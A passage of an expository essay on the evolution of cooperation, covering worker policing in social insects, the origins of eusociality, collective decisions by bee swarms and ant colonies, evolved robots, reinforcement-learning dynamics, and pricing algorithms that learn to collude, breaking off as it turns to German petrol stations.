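(1/*k*)(3/8) + (1 − 1/*k*)(1/8) = 1/8 + 1/(4*k*)

A worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is 3/8 when the queen has one mate, 1/4 when she has two and 0.15 when she has ten. Her relatedness to the queen's sons, who are her brothers, is always 1/4. With more than two mates, a worker is therefore more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and she gains if a queen-laid egg replaces another worker's egg. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so a honeybee worker does best by laying eggs herself and destroying other workers' eggs.

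Biologists call the destruction of these eggs worker policing. It avoids the free-rider problem of a common fund, because a worker who replaces a nephew with a brother gains about 0.1 in relatedness even if no other worker does the same. She only has to find the egg and eat it. The queen also gains, however many times she has mated, because she is twice as closely related to her sons as to her grandsons.

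Even when the queen has mated only once, below the two-mate boundary, selection can favor policing if laying workers neglect their other work or if killing male eggs leaves room to raise more females.

### Nine eggs out of 1,340

Ratnieks and Visscher tested the prediction on honeybees in 1989. According to Ratnieks's *Male Production*, a set of lecture slides, they took queen-laid eggs from colonies with a queen and worker-laid eggs from colonies without one. They moved both kinds into neighbouring drone cells, where bees raise males, and put the comb into another colony, above a grille that kept that colony's queen away. Within an hour, many of the worker-laid eggs were gone.

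Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) report that 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs (0.7%) remained after 24 hours, compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs (45%). More than half of the queen-laid eggs also disappeared, so the relevant measure is the ratio of the two survival rates. A worker-laid egg was 98.5% less likely to survive than a queen-laid egg.

Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (2008), reject one research group's suggestion that the bees were simply clearing away eggs that would never hatch. Honeybees do not remove dead queen-laid eggs in the same way, and colonies that have lost their queen raise large numbers of workers' sons, so worker-laid eggs are generally viable.

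In undisturbed honeybee colonies with a queen, workers lay about 7% of the male eggs, but only about 0.1% of the adult males are their sons. The second figure comes from colonies Visscher set up in which the queen carried two copies of a gene for a pale body and her mates carried the normal version. All the queen's sons were pale, but half of the workers' sons had the normal colour. He found 37 normal-coloured males among the equivalent of 28,980, after correcting for the workers' sons he could not tell from the queen's.

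### Policing across species

If relatedness explains policing, worker policing should be most common in species where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Ratnieks's slides summarise a comparison that supports this. Worker policing occurred in all seven such species with observations, but in only 7 of 34 others. In a larger set of 90 species, workers' sons made up an average of 0.14% of males in the 15 species where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% in the other 75.

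Related species often resemble each other because they inherited a trait from the same ancestor, so the ninety species can't be treated as independent tests. The result held when the researchers allowed for this. But an earlier comparison of 50 species found no effect of relatedness on who produces the males. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), a journal's summary of that work, concludes that workers stop each other from laying eggs because this makes the colony more efficient, and not purely because of relatedness.

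The two explanations are compatible, because relatedness seems to be enough to make policing evolve, but policing can also evolve without it. Seven species in the larger comparison police even though relatedness does not favor it, and Ratnieks and Wenseleers acknowledge that many species with once-mated queens have few or no workers' sons.

Egg eating may not always have evolved as policing, either. Workers of the ant *Camponotus floridanus* eat worker-laid eggs, but they are very unlikely to lay any while a fertile queen is present. Even without a queen, they took about 60 days to start laying. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* (2024) suggests that the ants may follow a general rule of destroying unfamiliar eggs. Such a rule would still remove the gain from laying, even if it evolved for another reason.

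### Enforced altruism

Policing explains why workers' eggs disappear, and it may also explain why most honeybee workers never lay any. Fewer than one in a thousand has active ovaries while the queen is alive. Ratnieks and Wenseleers classify altruism by why selection favours it, not by what a bee wants. They call it voluntary when selection favours it because helpers are related to those they help, and enforced when selection favours it because others would thwart selfish behaviour.

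Suppose that nobody polices, so that we can see how much altruism could arise from relatedness alone. The colony has *e* workers that only lay eggs and *w* workers that only work. Let *R* be the relatedness among workers. Without policing, nearly all males in a large colony are workers' sons. This makes males count for more in later generations, so relatedness to a son is now 1 and relatedness to a sister or nephew is *R*.

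A worker who switches to laying obtains a share of 1/*e* of the males. Each son replaces an average nephew, so her gain is (1 − *R*)/*e*. But the colony loses 1/*w* of its labour and raises fewer young queens and males, which costs her 2*R*/*w*. The gain and the loss are equal when the proportion of workers that lay is:

*e*/(*e* + *w*) = (1 − *R*)/(1 + *R*)

If the queen has mated once, relatedness among workers (*R*) is 0.75 and 14% of workers should lay eggs. In the honeybee, *R* is about 0.3 and 54% should lay. Relatedness alone therefore cannot explain why almost no honeybee workers lay.

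Wenseleers and Ratnieks examined the effect of policing in the honeybee and nine species of wasp, the only species for which they had all the necessary measurements. The table shows five of these species, along with the formula's prediction. It measures policing by how much lower a worker-laid egg's chance of survival is than a queen-laid egg's.

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Policing | Laying workers, with queen | Laying workers, without queen | Formula, no policing |
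|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36% | 54% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 30% | 32% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 12% | 19% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% | 17% |
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32% | 26% | 14% |

Across the ten species, fewer workers lay eggs where policing is more effective, with a correlation of −0.94. The pattern holds without the two extreme cases, the honeybee and the paper wasp. Among the other eight species, under 3% of workers lay eggs in the three where policing is at least 98% effective, compared with 5.7% to 11.9% in the other five.

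In colonies with a queen, more workers lay eggs in species where workers are more closely related, the opposite of what we would expect if their altruism were voluntary. Wenseleers and Ratnieks explain this by policing, which tends to be stricter where relatedness is low. Once the queen is gone, policing stops and the pattern reverses, with fewer workers laying where they are more closely related. Relatedness therefore does promote altruism, but policing hides this effect in colonies with a queen.

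The table covers only ten species, and some don't fit the policing explanation neatly. If policing were all that held workers back, laying should increase when the queen disappears. It does in the honeybee and the common wasp, but it stays the same in the Norwegian wasp, whose colonies normally destroy most worker-laid eggs, and falls in the paper wasp. Losing the queen also leaves the colony without a supply of queen-laid eggs to raise. The honeybee figures are therefore strong evidence that something about a colony with a queen suppresses laying, but they don't show that policing is the cause.

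### How strict policing has to be

In *When Resistance Is Useless*, Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) call restraint "acquiescence" when it evolves because policing has removed the advantage of selfishness. They calculated how effective policing must be for selection to stop favouring egg-laying by any worker.

Suppose no worker in a colony of *n* lays, and then one begins to. The queen lays *q* times as many male eggs as she does, and a worker-laid egg has a fraction *S* of a queen-laid egg's chance of survival. The new layer replaces a share *S*/*q* of the queen's sons with her own and gains 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 for each. She also stops working, which reduces the colony's output by 1/*n* and costs her 1/4 + *R*, for the brothers and sisters it no longer raises. Laying does not pay if:

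*S* < (1 + 4*R*)*q*/*n*

In a honeybee colony with 35,000 workers and a queen who lays 25 times as many male eggs as a laying worker, policing must be more than 99.8% effective. In a hornet colony of 400 workers, 97.7% is enough. Larger colonies need stricter policing because each worker's labour matters less to the total, just as each contribution does in a common fund shared by ten thousand people.

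Measured policing in honeybees is 98.5%, slightly below their threshold, so a few workers should still lay eggs, and a few do. Hornets fit the prediction less well. Their measured policing is 98.0%, just above their threshold, yet 2.8% of workers have active ovaries. The hornet figure comes from only 79 worker-laid eggs, though, so the true value could easily be below the threshold.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks compare their result with the claim that better law enforcement reduces crime. A burglar may stay at home because he has considered the risk of arrest, but a wasp can refrain from laying without knowing that other wasps would eat her eggs. Over many generations, workers that spent effort on eggs that would be eaten passed on fewer genes than workers that spent it on the colony. Some ants do punish laying workers directly, and in certain species these attacks make the worker's ovaries shrink.

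Bees also coerce larvae. In most species a female larva has more to gain by becoming a queen than a worker, and Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that 56% of honeybee larvae would become queens if they could choose. Only about 0.01% do, because adult workers control the food and give most larvae too little. In stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, queens are no larger than workers and grow up in identical sealed cells, so the adults cannot prevent larvae from becoming queens by underfeeding them. Up to 20% of the females become queens, which matches the share calculated for species whose queens mate once. The colony needs only one or two new queens a year, and workers kill the rest.

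### What becomes of Hobbes's claim

Private and common good differ among honeybees, contrary to Hobbes, who thought bees could do without a coercive power because the two were the same. A worker gains most from having her own sons, but other workers prevent this by destroying her eggs. Some insects evade this kind of policing. Workers of the Cape honeybee lay eggs that other workers fail to remove, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their mother, the queen.

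But honeybee workers police each other, with no sovereign to coerce them, and each of them gains from it. A bumblebee queen can police her small colony herself, whereas no queen could inspect the eggs of 50,000 workers. Unlike Hobbes's subjects, honeybee workers have no agreement to enforce and don't need to foresee what would happen without policing.

He was also partly right about how bees would live without coercion. A queenless honeybee colony is the nearest a hive comes to a state of nature, and it does not become a war of all against all. Work continues, though less efficiently, because laying workers fight and produce more eggs than the colony can raise. Ratnieks and Wenseleers conclude that insect societies would still function without coercion, but with much less altruism. The University of Sussex's *Conflict resolution*, which describes Ratnieks's research, calls workers "to some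 degree oppressed" but says they are not slaves, because they gain by raising brothers and sisters.

Policing can also sustain cooperation without relatedness. *Evolutionary Foundations of Cooperation and Group Cohesion* (Frank, 2009) models a group whose members compete for a shared resource, each at an intensity between 0 and 1. A member that competes harder than the others gets a larger share, but the resource shrinks as the average intensity rises. If *r* measures how closely members resemble the rest of their group, competition settles at an intensity of 1 − *r* and a fraction *r* of the resource survives, so unrelated members (*r* = 0) destroy all of it.

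Suppose that policing suppresses a fraction *P* of the competition and divides the same fraction of the resource equally. Unrelated members still compete at full intensity, but only a fraction 1 − *P* of that competition has any effect, so a fraction *P* of the resource survives. Ignoring any losses from policing itself, policing of 0.3 therefore preserves as much for strangers as a relatedness of 0.3 preserves for relatives who don't police. Unlike honeybee workers, the strangers in Frank's model remain as selfish as before, because competing carries no separate penalty that would make them stop.

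### Monogamous ancestors

Policing is a poor explanation of how insect societies began, because it requires workers to exist already. Hume made the same kind of objection to the idea that conventions began with promises. The main alternative explanation is that the first helpers were closely related to those they helped.

Boomsma (2009), in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality*, explains why eusociality, in which some individuals specialise in helping others reproduce, would depend so much on a mother's mating habits. If a mother mates with one male for life, her daughter's average relatedness to siblings is 1/2 (3/4 for sisters and 1/4 for brothers), the same as to her own offspring. Under Hamilton's rule, helping then spreads if it adds even slightly more siblings than the offspring the helper gives up. If the mother mates equally with two males, average relatedness to siblings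 drops to 3/8, and a helper has to raise more than four extra siblings for every three offspring she gives up.

In *Ancestral monogamy shows kin selection is key to the evolution of eusociality* (2008), Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues used a family tree of 267 living species of eusocial ants, bees and wasps to infer the most probable mating habits of their ancestors. Eusociality had arisen independently eight times in these groups, and each time females appeared to have mated with only one male. Mating with many males evolved later. Hughes and colleagues regard this result as incompatible with the biologist E. O. Wilson's proposal that close relatedness was a consequence of living in colonies rather than a cause.

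Hughes and colleagues also found that in all species whose queens typically have more than two effective mates, workers have lost the ability to mate and become queens themselves. This is expected if high relatedness was needed until workers could no longer leave and breed alone. But the researchers could not tell whether single mating was already present in the solitary ancestors or appeared together with eusociality.

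A family tree of this kind can show which trait appeared first, but not that it caused the other. Wilson told Scientific American, in *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*, that the data leave out many lineages that never became eusocial. This matters because the strength of the evidence depends on how common single mating was among all ancestral lineages. If half of them had mated singly, eight out of eight would occur by chance only once in 256 times, but if 95% had, it would occur about two times in three. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* (2015) argues that most ancestral species probably did mate singly. All eight lineages also produce males from unfertilised eggs, but so do their solitary relatives, so the eight cases alone can't show that this caused eusociality.

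Comparisons can provide stronger evidence when they include lineages in which the trait did not evolve. *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants* (2024) reconstructed the ancestors of ants that evolved several types of worker and of ants that kept only one. The ancestors of the first group had colonies more than 3.5 times as large as those of the second, but queen mating frequency did not clearly differ. This provides the comparison that the study of monogamy lacks, although a third factor could still have affected both colony size and the number of worker types.

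Family trees leave open whether eusociality could have evolved without monogamy, but models help answer the question. Nonacs (2011), in *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation*, simulated the spread of genes for helping. Under a wide range of conditions, helping spread faster when mothers mated several times, because mixed broods were more likely to contain at least one helper. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* (2025) found that eusociality in a paper wasp could in principle evolve with two or even three mates if colonies grew fast enough. At the wasp's observed growth rate, however, it could evolve only with one mate, and only if daughters helped for enough of the early season.

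Coercion may even have played a part in the origin of eusociality. In a recent model by Rees-Baylis and colleagues, mothers underfeed some daughters, which can lead those daughters to become helpers even when siblings are less closely related. Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, replies that they modelled situations that have not occurred in nature. Their model fixes the number of mates, and they say that single mating might well evolve if that number could change. Ratnieks and Wenseleers had already doubted the idea in 2008, arguing that eusociality should be more common than it is if mothers could start a society simply by coercing their daughters.

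High relatedness probably made it much easier for these societies to arise, although it may not have been necessary. It cannot be the main reason honeybee workers behave so altruistically today, because queens now have many mates and relatedness among workers has fallen to about 0.3. Policing is a better explanation for the workers' altruism today. The main cause of cooperation can therefore change over time even in a single lineage, and neither relatedness nor policing involves reasoning.

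### How a swarm chooses a home

When a honeybee colony divides, a queen leaves with thousands of workers, and the swarm hangs in a cluster while some bees look for a new home. The whole swarm needs to settle in the same place, and preferably a good one. The bees' procedure can be written as an algorithm with four parts.

1. **Scouting.** Scouts search for cavities. A scout who finds one inspects it and responds to its quality without having to visit any others.
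2. **Graded dances.** She returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance, whose angle and length indicate the direction and distance of the site. She dances longer for a better site. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site for themselves and may then dance for it too. Each scout dances less after each visit and eventually stops.
3. **Stop signals.** Scouts who support one site butt bees that are dancing for another and give a short buzz. A dancer who receives enough of these signals stops dancing.
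4. **Quorum.** When enough scouts are present at one site at the same time, they return and prompt the others to warm up their flight muscles. The swarm then takes off for that site.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that dancing doubles the number of scouts at a good site each round and multiplies the number at a mediocre site by 1.5. The mediocre site was found first and has eight scouts, while the good one has four. After three rounds, the good site has 32 and the mediocre one has 27. With a quorum of 30, the swarm chooses the good site, but with a quorum of 12, it moves to the mediocre site after the first round. A higher quorum gives the better site time to catch up, but the swarm waits longer in the open.

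Stop signals help bees choose between two sites that are about equally good. If 20 bees dance for one site and 18 for the other, each dancer in the smaller group receives more stop signals than each dancer in the larger group. The smaller group therefore shrinks faster, and the larger group's slight lead grows until it is decisive.

Honeybees find food in much the same way. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* reports that foragers do not compare food sources or the dances for them. They return more persistently to good sources and recruit more energetically for them, so the sources in effect compete for foragers. Foragers also use stop signals, directing them at bees that are recruiting for a source where the signaller has met danger.

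The nest search works without policing because the scouts have little to gain by cheating. A scout who exaggerated a poor site might have to live in it, whereas a worker who lays an egg in the hive benefits at the others' expense. Each recruited scout also inspects a site before dancing for it, so a swarm is fairly safe from the kind of deception Hobbes worried about, in which people use words to make evil look good.

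### Colonies that are more consistent than ants

Economists call an agent rational if its choices are consistent, and experimenters can test this in groups as well as in individuals. Single insects often fail this test. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes experiments in which foraging wasps and honeybees had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt compared single ants with whole colonies of *Temnothorax*, small ants that readily move house when their nest is damaged. One of their tests used decoys. The ants prefer dark nests with narrow entrances. Suppose nest A is darker than nest B, but B has a narrower entrance. The experimenter adds a decoy nest that is as dark as A but has an even wider entrance. The decoy is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B. A consistent chooser should ignore it, but one that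 judges the nests by comparing them with each other may now favour A, because only A is clearly better than another nest.

Single ants were susceptible to decoys and chose worse when they had too many nests to consider, but colonies had neither problem, according to the summary in *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (2026).

This is probably because an ant in a colony rarely has to compare anything. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a simple model that reproduces the behaviour of real colonies. Each ant that finds a nest either rejects it and keeps searching, or accepts it and recruits others. Adding a decoy doesn't change whether an ant finds nest A good enough, so it doesn't bias her response.

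Such yes-or-no answers can still pick out the better nest if ants have different standards. Suppose ten ants each have a different minimum score for accepting a nest, from 1 to 10. Six of them will accept a nest that scores 6, and eight will accept one that scores 8. If every ant's minimum were 5, all ten would accept both nests and the colony could not tell them apart. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, found that workers of the ant *Myrmica kotokui* do vary in this way and that their colonies preferred the better of two options. They compare the mechanism to a brain, whose nerve cells also give only yes-or-no responses.

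Such a colony behaves as if it ranked the available nests, although no ant needs to know the ranking. Consistent choice by a group is therefore not evidence of deliberation, even when its members have brains. Nor does it show that a colony would be consistent about everything, since both the model and the experiments concern a decision on which the ants' interests agree.

The contrast between colonies and single ants also has limits. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* adds to evidence that single ants can compare nests, which may be useful when a colony has split between two sites and has to reunite. It also warns that workers rarely decide alone and did not evolve to do so, so a worker tested in isolation may lack information it would normally have. The acorn-ant study cites an experiment in which colonies outperformed single ants when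 two nests were hard to tell apart, but did worse when the difference was obvious.

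## Experiments with robots and simple learning programs

Hamilton's rule compares relatedness with the ratio of the helper's loss to the others' gain. It is hard to test exactly in ants, because biologists can estimate how closely two ants are related but can seldom measure the loss or the gain. With robots, the experimenter sets all three quantities. She also knows what is inside each robot, so she knows whether it is reasoning.

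### Robots that share food

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots in an arena with eight food items. A robot earned a reward by pushing an item to a white wall. It could keep the reward or give it up, in which case the other seven robots divided a reward of a different size. A network with 33 connections linked each robot's sensors to its wheels and to its decision about sharing, and a separate gene set the strength of each connection. The robots had no memory of past encounters.

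The genes started with random values, so the first generation behaved arbitrarily. A robot's chance of passing on its genes was proportional to the rewards it collected, and mutation and recombination produced new variants. Waibel and colleagues controlled relatedness by cloning. In some groups, three robots were copies of one individual, three of another and two of a third. Seven of the 28 possible pairs in such a group were clones, so relatedness was 1/4. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and ran each combination in twenty populations for 500 generations.

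The simulated robots followed Hamilton's rule in every treatment. Sharing became common when relatedness was above the ratio of cost to benefit and rare when it was below. When the two were equal, the average level of sharing stayed near its starting value of one half and the populations drifted apart, as expected if selection favours neither behaviour.

This result was not guaranteed, because the simple form of the rule assumes that genes have small, separate effects. In these robots, a mutation could alter foraging and sharing together, and in almost 60% of the tests its effect depended on which variant of another gene the robot had. But the experimenters kept the important assumption that a robot's loss from sharing and the benefit to others stayed the same whatever the rest of the group did. Real animals often gain more from help when others are helping too, so the rule might predict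 their behaviour less accurately.

Relatedness matters less when robots gain nothing by acting selfishly. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes an earlier arena with small tokens that one robot could push and large tokens that needed at least two. A small token rewarded only the robot that pushed it, while a large one rewarded the whole group. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, robots evolved to push large tokens together when those were the only tokens available. When there were also small tokens, unrelated robots pushed those, while related robots pushed the large ones even though this reduced their own rewards.

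Selection can even produce robots that avoid helping. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* paired robots without memory either with clones of themselves or with random partners. Helping became common among the clones. To measure how often the randomly paired robots would help by accident, the experimenters made their partners invisible. These robots helped less often when they could see their partners than when they could not.

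### Whether a swarm can be rational

These robots inherited their behaviour, but robots can also learn to cooperate while they work. Kaminka (2025), in *Swarms can be rational*, considers robots that carry items to a nest and get in one another's way at the entrance. The swarm may collect more if a robot on its way in backs off to let another out, but the robot that backs off loses working time. No robot has access to the swarm's total, so none can measure whether its choice helped the swarm.

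Suppose, with invented numbers, that two robots meet and have 60 seconds until their next collision. If the first pushes forward, it loses 2 seconds and the other loses 20. If it backs off, it loses 6 seconds and the other loses 2. A robot rewarded only for its own working time will push forward. Kaminka's solution is to subtract the other robot's lost time from the first robot's reward.

| First robot's choice | Own working time | Other's working time | Total | New reward |
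|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push forward | 58 | 40 | 98 | 58 − 20 = 38 |
| Back off | 54 | 58 | 112 | 54 − 2 = 52 |

Backing off raises both the total and the new reward by 14, so the robot's best choice for itself is now also the best for both robots. The new reward is the robot's contribution to the total, assuming there would have been no collision if that robot had been absent. The other robot would then have worked for all 60 seconds, so a total of 98 gives a reward of 98 − 60 = 38.

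A real robot cannot measure how long other robots are delayed, so it estimates their total delay by multiplying its own average delay by the number of neighbours it can sense. Kaminka concedes that this estimate has no formal basis and that he knows of no proof that robots learning this way will reach the best joint outcome. His evidence comes from experiments over fifteen years, in which he and his colleagues had real and simulated robots learn which collision-avoidance routine to use. These robots did better than ones with hand-tuned routines. The swarms usually divided into groups that used different routines, although the robots were physically identical. Occasionally the robots learned to move about without achieving anything, because the reward counted time spent on the task even when the task program was ineffective.

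Kaminka concludes that both the swarm and its members are rational. This is fair in the economist's sense, since each robot maximises its reward. But the engineer has already removed the conflict of interest by making each robot bear the losses it causes, so the robots face a coordination problem rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. The model therefore shows that one can describe simple robots as rational players, but it does not show that rational choice explains cooperation among players whose interests conflict. Kaminka leaves open whether locusts or other swarming animals respond to anything like his reward.

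### How trial and error resembles evolution

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. One of the simplest versions is Cross learning, which dates from 1973. The program keeps a probability for each action and chooses at random according to those probabilities. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, give the rule for updating the probability *p* of an action after a reward *r*:

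- If the program took the action, *p* rises by *αr*(1 − *p*).
- If it took another action, *p* falls by *αrp*.

Here *α* is the learning rate, a small number that determines how much the program changes after each round.

Suppose two such programs play the house-sitters' Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperating half the time, with *α* at 0.01. A program's average reward is 2 when it cooperates and 3 when it defects. Cooperating therefore raises its probability of cooperating by 0.01 on average, and defecting lowers it by 0.015. Since it does each half the time, the probability falls by an average of 0.0025 per round. Both actions are rewarded, but defection is rewarded more, so it gradually replaces cooperation.

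In general, the average change in the probability of an action is:

*αp*(*f* − *F*)

Here *f* is the average reward for that action, and *F* is the program's average reward over all its actions. Apart from *α*, this is the replicator equation. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit* (2020) explains that a population with a certain mixture of types in the evolutionary model is like a single learner with a certain mixture of actions. In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) gave conditions under which the learning process follows the equation when the steps become very small. When those conditions fail, probability matching also affects the outcome.

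The link explains why independent learners learn to defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, just as a randomly paired population does. At a learning rate of 0.01, a pair of programs that starts out cooperating 99% of the time should be defecting 99% of the time after about 920 rounds. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) finds the same outcome in a very large population of Cross learners. Each program adjusts to the payoffs from its own actions, and in the one-shot game it cannot make its partner more cooperative.

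A different learning rule may not help. Zhang and colleagues built an algorithm that follows other evolutionary equations. Unlike the replicator equation, these let a learner adopt an action it never uses if that action would have a higher payoff. This helped in variants of rock-paper-scissors whose payoffs changed without warning, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma defection always has the higher payoff.

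Learning programs that keep experimenting continue to cooperate a little. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) describes learners that follow the replicator equation with an added term for exploration, so neither action dies out. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, though, these learners end up cooperating only in random trials. Exploration may promote cooperation more when players' actions change the situation they face next. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) extends the theory to such games.

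### Partners, sanctions and memory

Learners can escape mutual defection if the game lets them learn more than whether to cooperate or defect, such as whom to interact with. In Skyrms and Pemantle's network model of the Stag Hunt, hunters learned by reinforcement whom to visit, and the stag hunters came to visit only each other. Choosing partners can also produce assortment in a Prisoner's Dilemma, as long as cooperators can keep defectors away.

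Sanctions are less reliable, because somebody has to give something up to impose them. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied ten learning agents that could each contribute 1 to add 3 to a common fund. All participants, including free riders, shared the fund equally, and agents that stayed out received 1. In a group of ten, an agent does better by free riding, so free riding spreads. Once fewer than a third of the participants contribute, free riders get less than 1 and do better by staying out. If only two agents are left in the game, contributing is worthwhile again. The simulated agents repeatedly went through this cycle.

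Dong and colleagues then let some agents contribute and give up 0.35 to take 2 away from a free rider. Free riding became less attractive, but so did punishing, because an agent that contributed without punishing got the same benefits and kept the 0.35. The punishers disappeared and the free riders returned. Economists and biologists call this a second-order free-rider problem. Honeybee workers largely avoid it because each gains by policing even if no other worker does.

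Punishment lasted if the punishers also punished contributors who did not punish. Even then, cooperation needed a favourable start, and only one of the three runs that Dong and colleagues show ended in stable cooperation. Their own remedy was to push agents that behave alike towards punishing alike, so that contributors and punishers tended to adopt whichever of the two behaviours was more common. This made a population of mostly punishers stable. They also report stable cooperation in more complicated games. But the designers built in the tendency to conform, so the experiment doesn't explain how self-interested learners would acquire it.

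Memory allows players to punish defection themselves, without a separate payment. A program that remembers the last round can learn to respond differently to a partner that cooperated and one that defected, and its partner can then learn that defection is followed by a worse round. The most detailed evidence that simple programs do this comes from simulated markets.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

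In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two programs set prices for competing products that each cost 1 to make. If each seller maximises only its current-period profit, both charge about 1.47. Their combined profit is highest when both charge a little over 1.9, but either could then gain customers by charging less. The sellers therefore face something like a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which charging a high price is cooperation and undercutting is defection.

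The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. Each program had 15 possible prices and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations and 3,375 combinations of a situation and a price. For each combination, the table holds an estimate of all the profit that will follow, with later profit counting for less. After each period, the program updates one estimate:

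new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate *α* was 0.15 in the researchers' main example. The discount factor *δ* was 0.95, so a profit counted for 5% less with each period of delay. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seller earns 10 per period while both prices are high. If this continues forever, it is worth 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200. Undercutting earns 14 in the first period, but if a price war usually follows, the program's highest estimate for the next situation may be only 190. Undercutting is then worth 14 + 0.95 × 190 = 194.5, which is less than 200, so the program keeps its price high. Its estimates include the effects of past price wars, although it has no representation of a rival or of punishment.

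In simulations with many different settings, average profits settled 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices. In the main example, the figure fell from 85% to 64% with three sellers and was still 56% with four.

High prices alone don't prove that programs are colluding. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak found that learning programs kept prices above the competitive level even when they had no memory and so could not punish anyone. Calvano and colleagues suspect that those programs had failed to learn the most profitable strategy. If so, this was not cooperation, because each seller's high price benefited the other only by accident.

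Calvano and colleagues tested whether their own programs punished undercutting. Once prices had settled, they forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other seller then cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the seller forced to cut its price ended up worse off, typically losing 3% to 4% of its discounted profit. After a small forced cut, both sellers charged even less in the next period, which is consistent with punishment but not with prices simply drifting back to their earlier level.

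The punishment is temporary, so it resembles Tit for Tat more than a threat to retaliate forever. Calvano and colleagues never saw their programs learn permanent retaliation. While programs are still experimenting, one will eventually cut its price at random. If the programs punished every cut forever, prices would stay low until another random change happened to end the punishment.

Removing the means of punishment also removed most of the extra profit. Programs without memory earned only slightly more than competitive sellers. When *δ* was cut to 0.35, so that later profits hardly counted, profits fell to 16% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Rounding prices to the available values could alone have produced about 12%.

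Whether these programs have foresight depends on the definition. They give weight to future profits, and cooperation largely disappears when that weight is removed. But they don't predict a rival's response or simulate price wars they haven't experienced. Their estimates summarise past experience, much as a wasp's inherited reluctance to lay eggs reflects what happened to the eggs of earlier wasps. Future payoffs can therefore sustain cooperation even among players that estimate them only from past experience.

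### Slow learning and fragile settings

The programs learned very slowly. In one typical setting, their behaviour took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. That would be about 2,300 years if sellers changed prices once a day, and more than nineteen months if they did so every minute. Calvano and colleagues chose a slow method because they wanted to know what the programs would eventually learn. They note that prices begin to rise much earlier, but accept that the time scale is an open issue.

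In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria only on time scales that are irrelevant to a firm's objective. They also object that the simulations commit competitors to the same algorithm. A real firm could choose a different program, or switch if its profits were poor, so researchers would have to explain why all the firms keep using the program that leads to high prices. Tinbergen Institute's *Study on autonomous algorithmic collusion as a threat to competition* (2026) announced the paper's publication in June 2026.

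The number of prices sellers can choose from also affects the results. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein simulated two sellers that take turns setting prices. They learned collusive equilibria when only a few prices were available. As the number of prices grew, they increasingly fell into cycles in which they charged different prices, although prices stayed above the competitive level.

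But the effect persisted when Calvano and colleagues varied the costs and the demand, although the profit gain shrank. With random changes in demand, it fell from 85% to between 70% and 80%. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2025) analyses the collusive strategies that learning agents adopt when they have a limited stock to sell, as airlines do. These simulations are good evidence that trial and error can produce cooperation backed by punishment, but much weaker evidence about what commercial pricing software does, since firms seldom disclose how their programs work.

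### Petrol stations in Germany

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for effects of pricing software in a real market. Software that sets petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017, and German stations must report their prices, which gives researchers and competitors a detailed record. The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from the prices.

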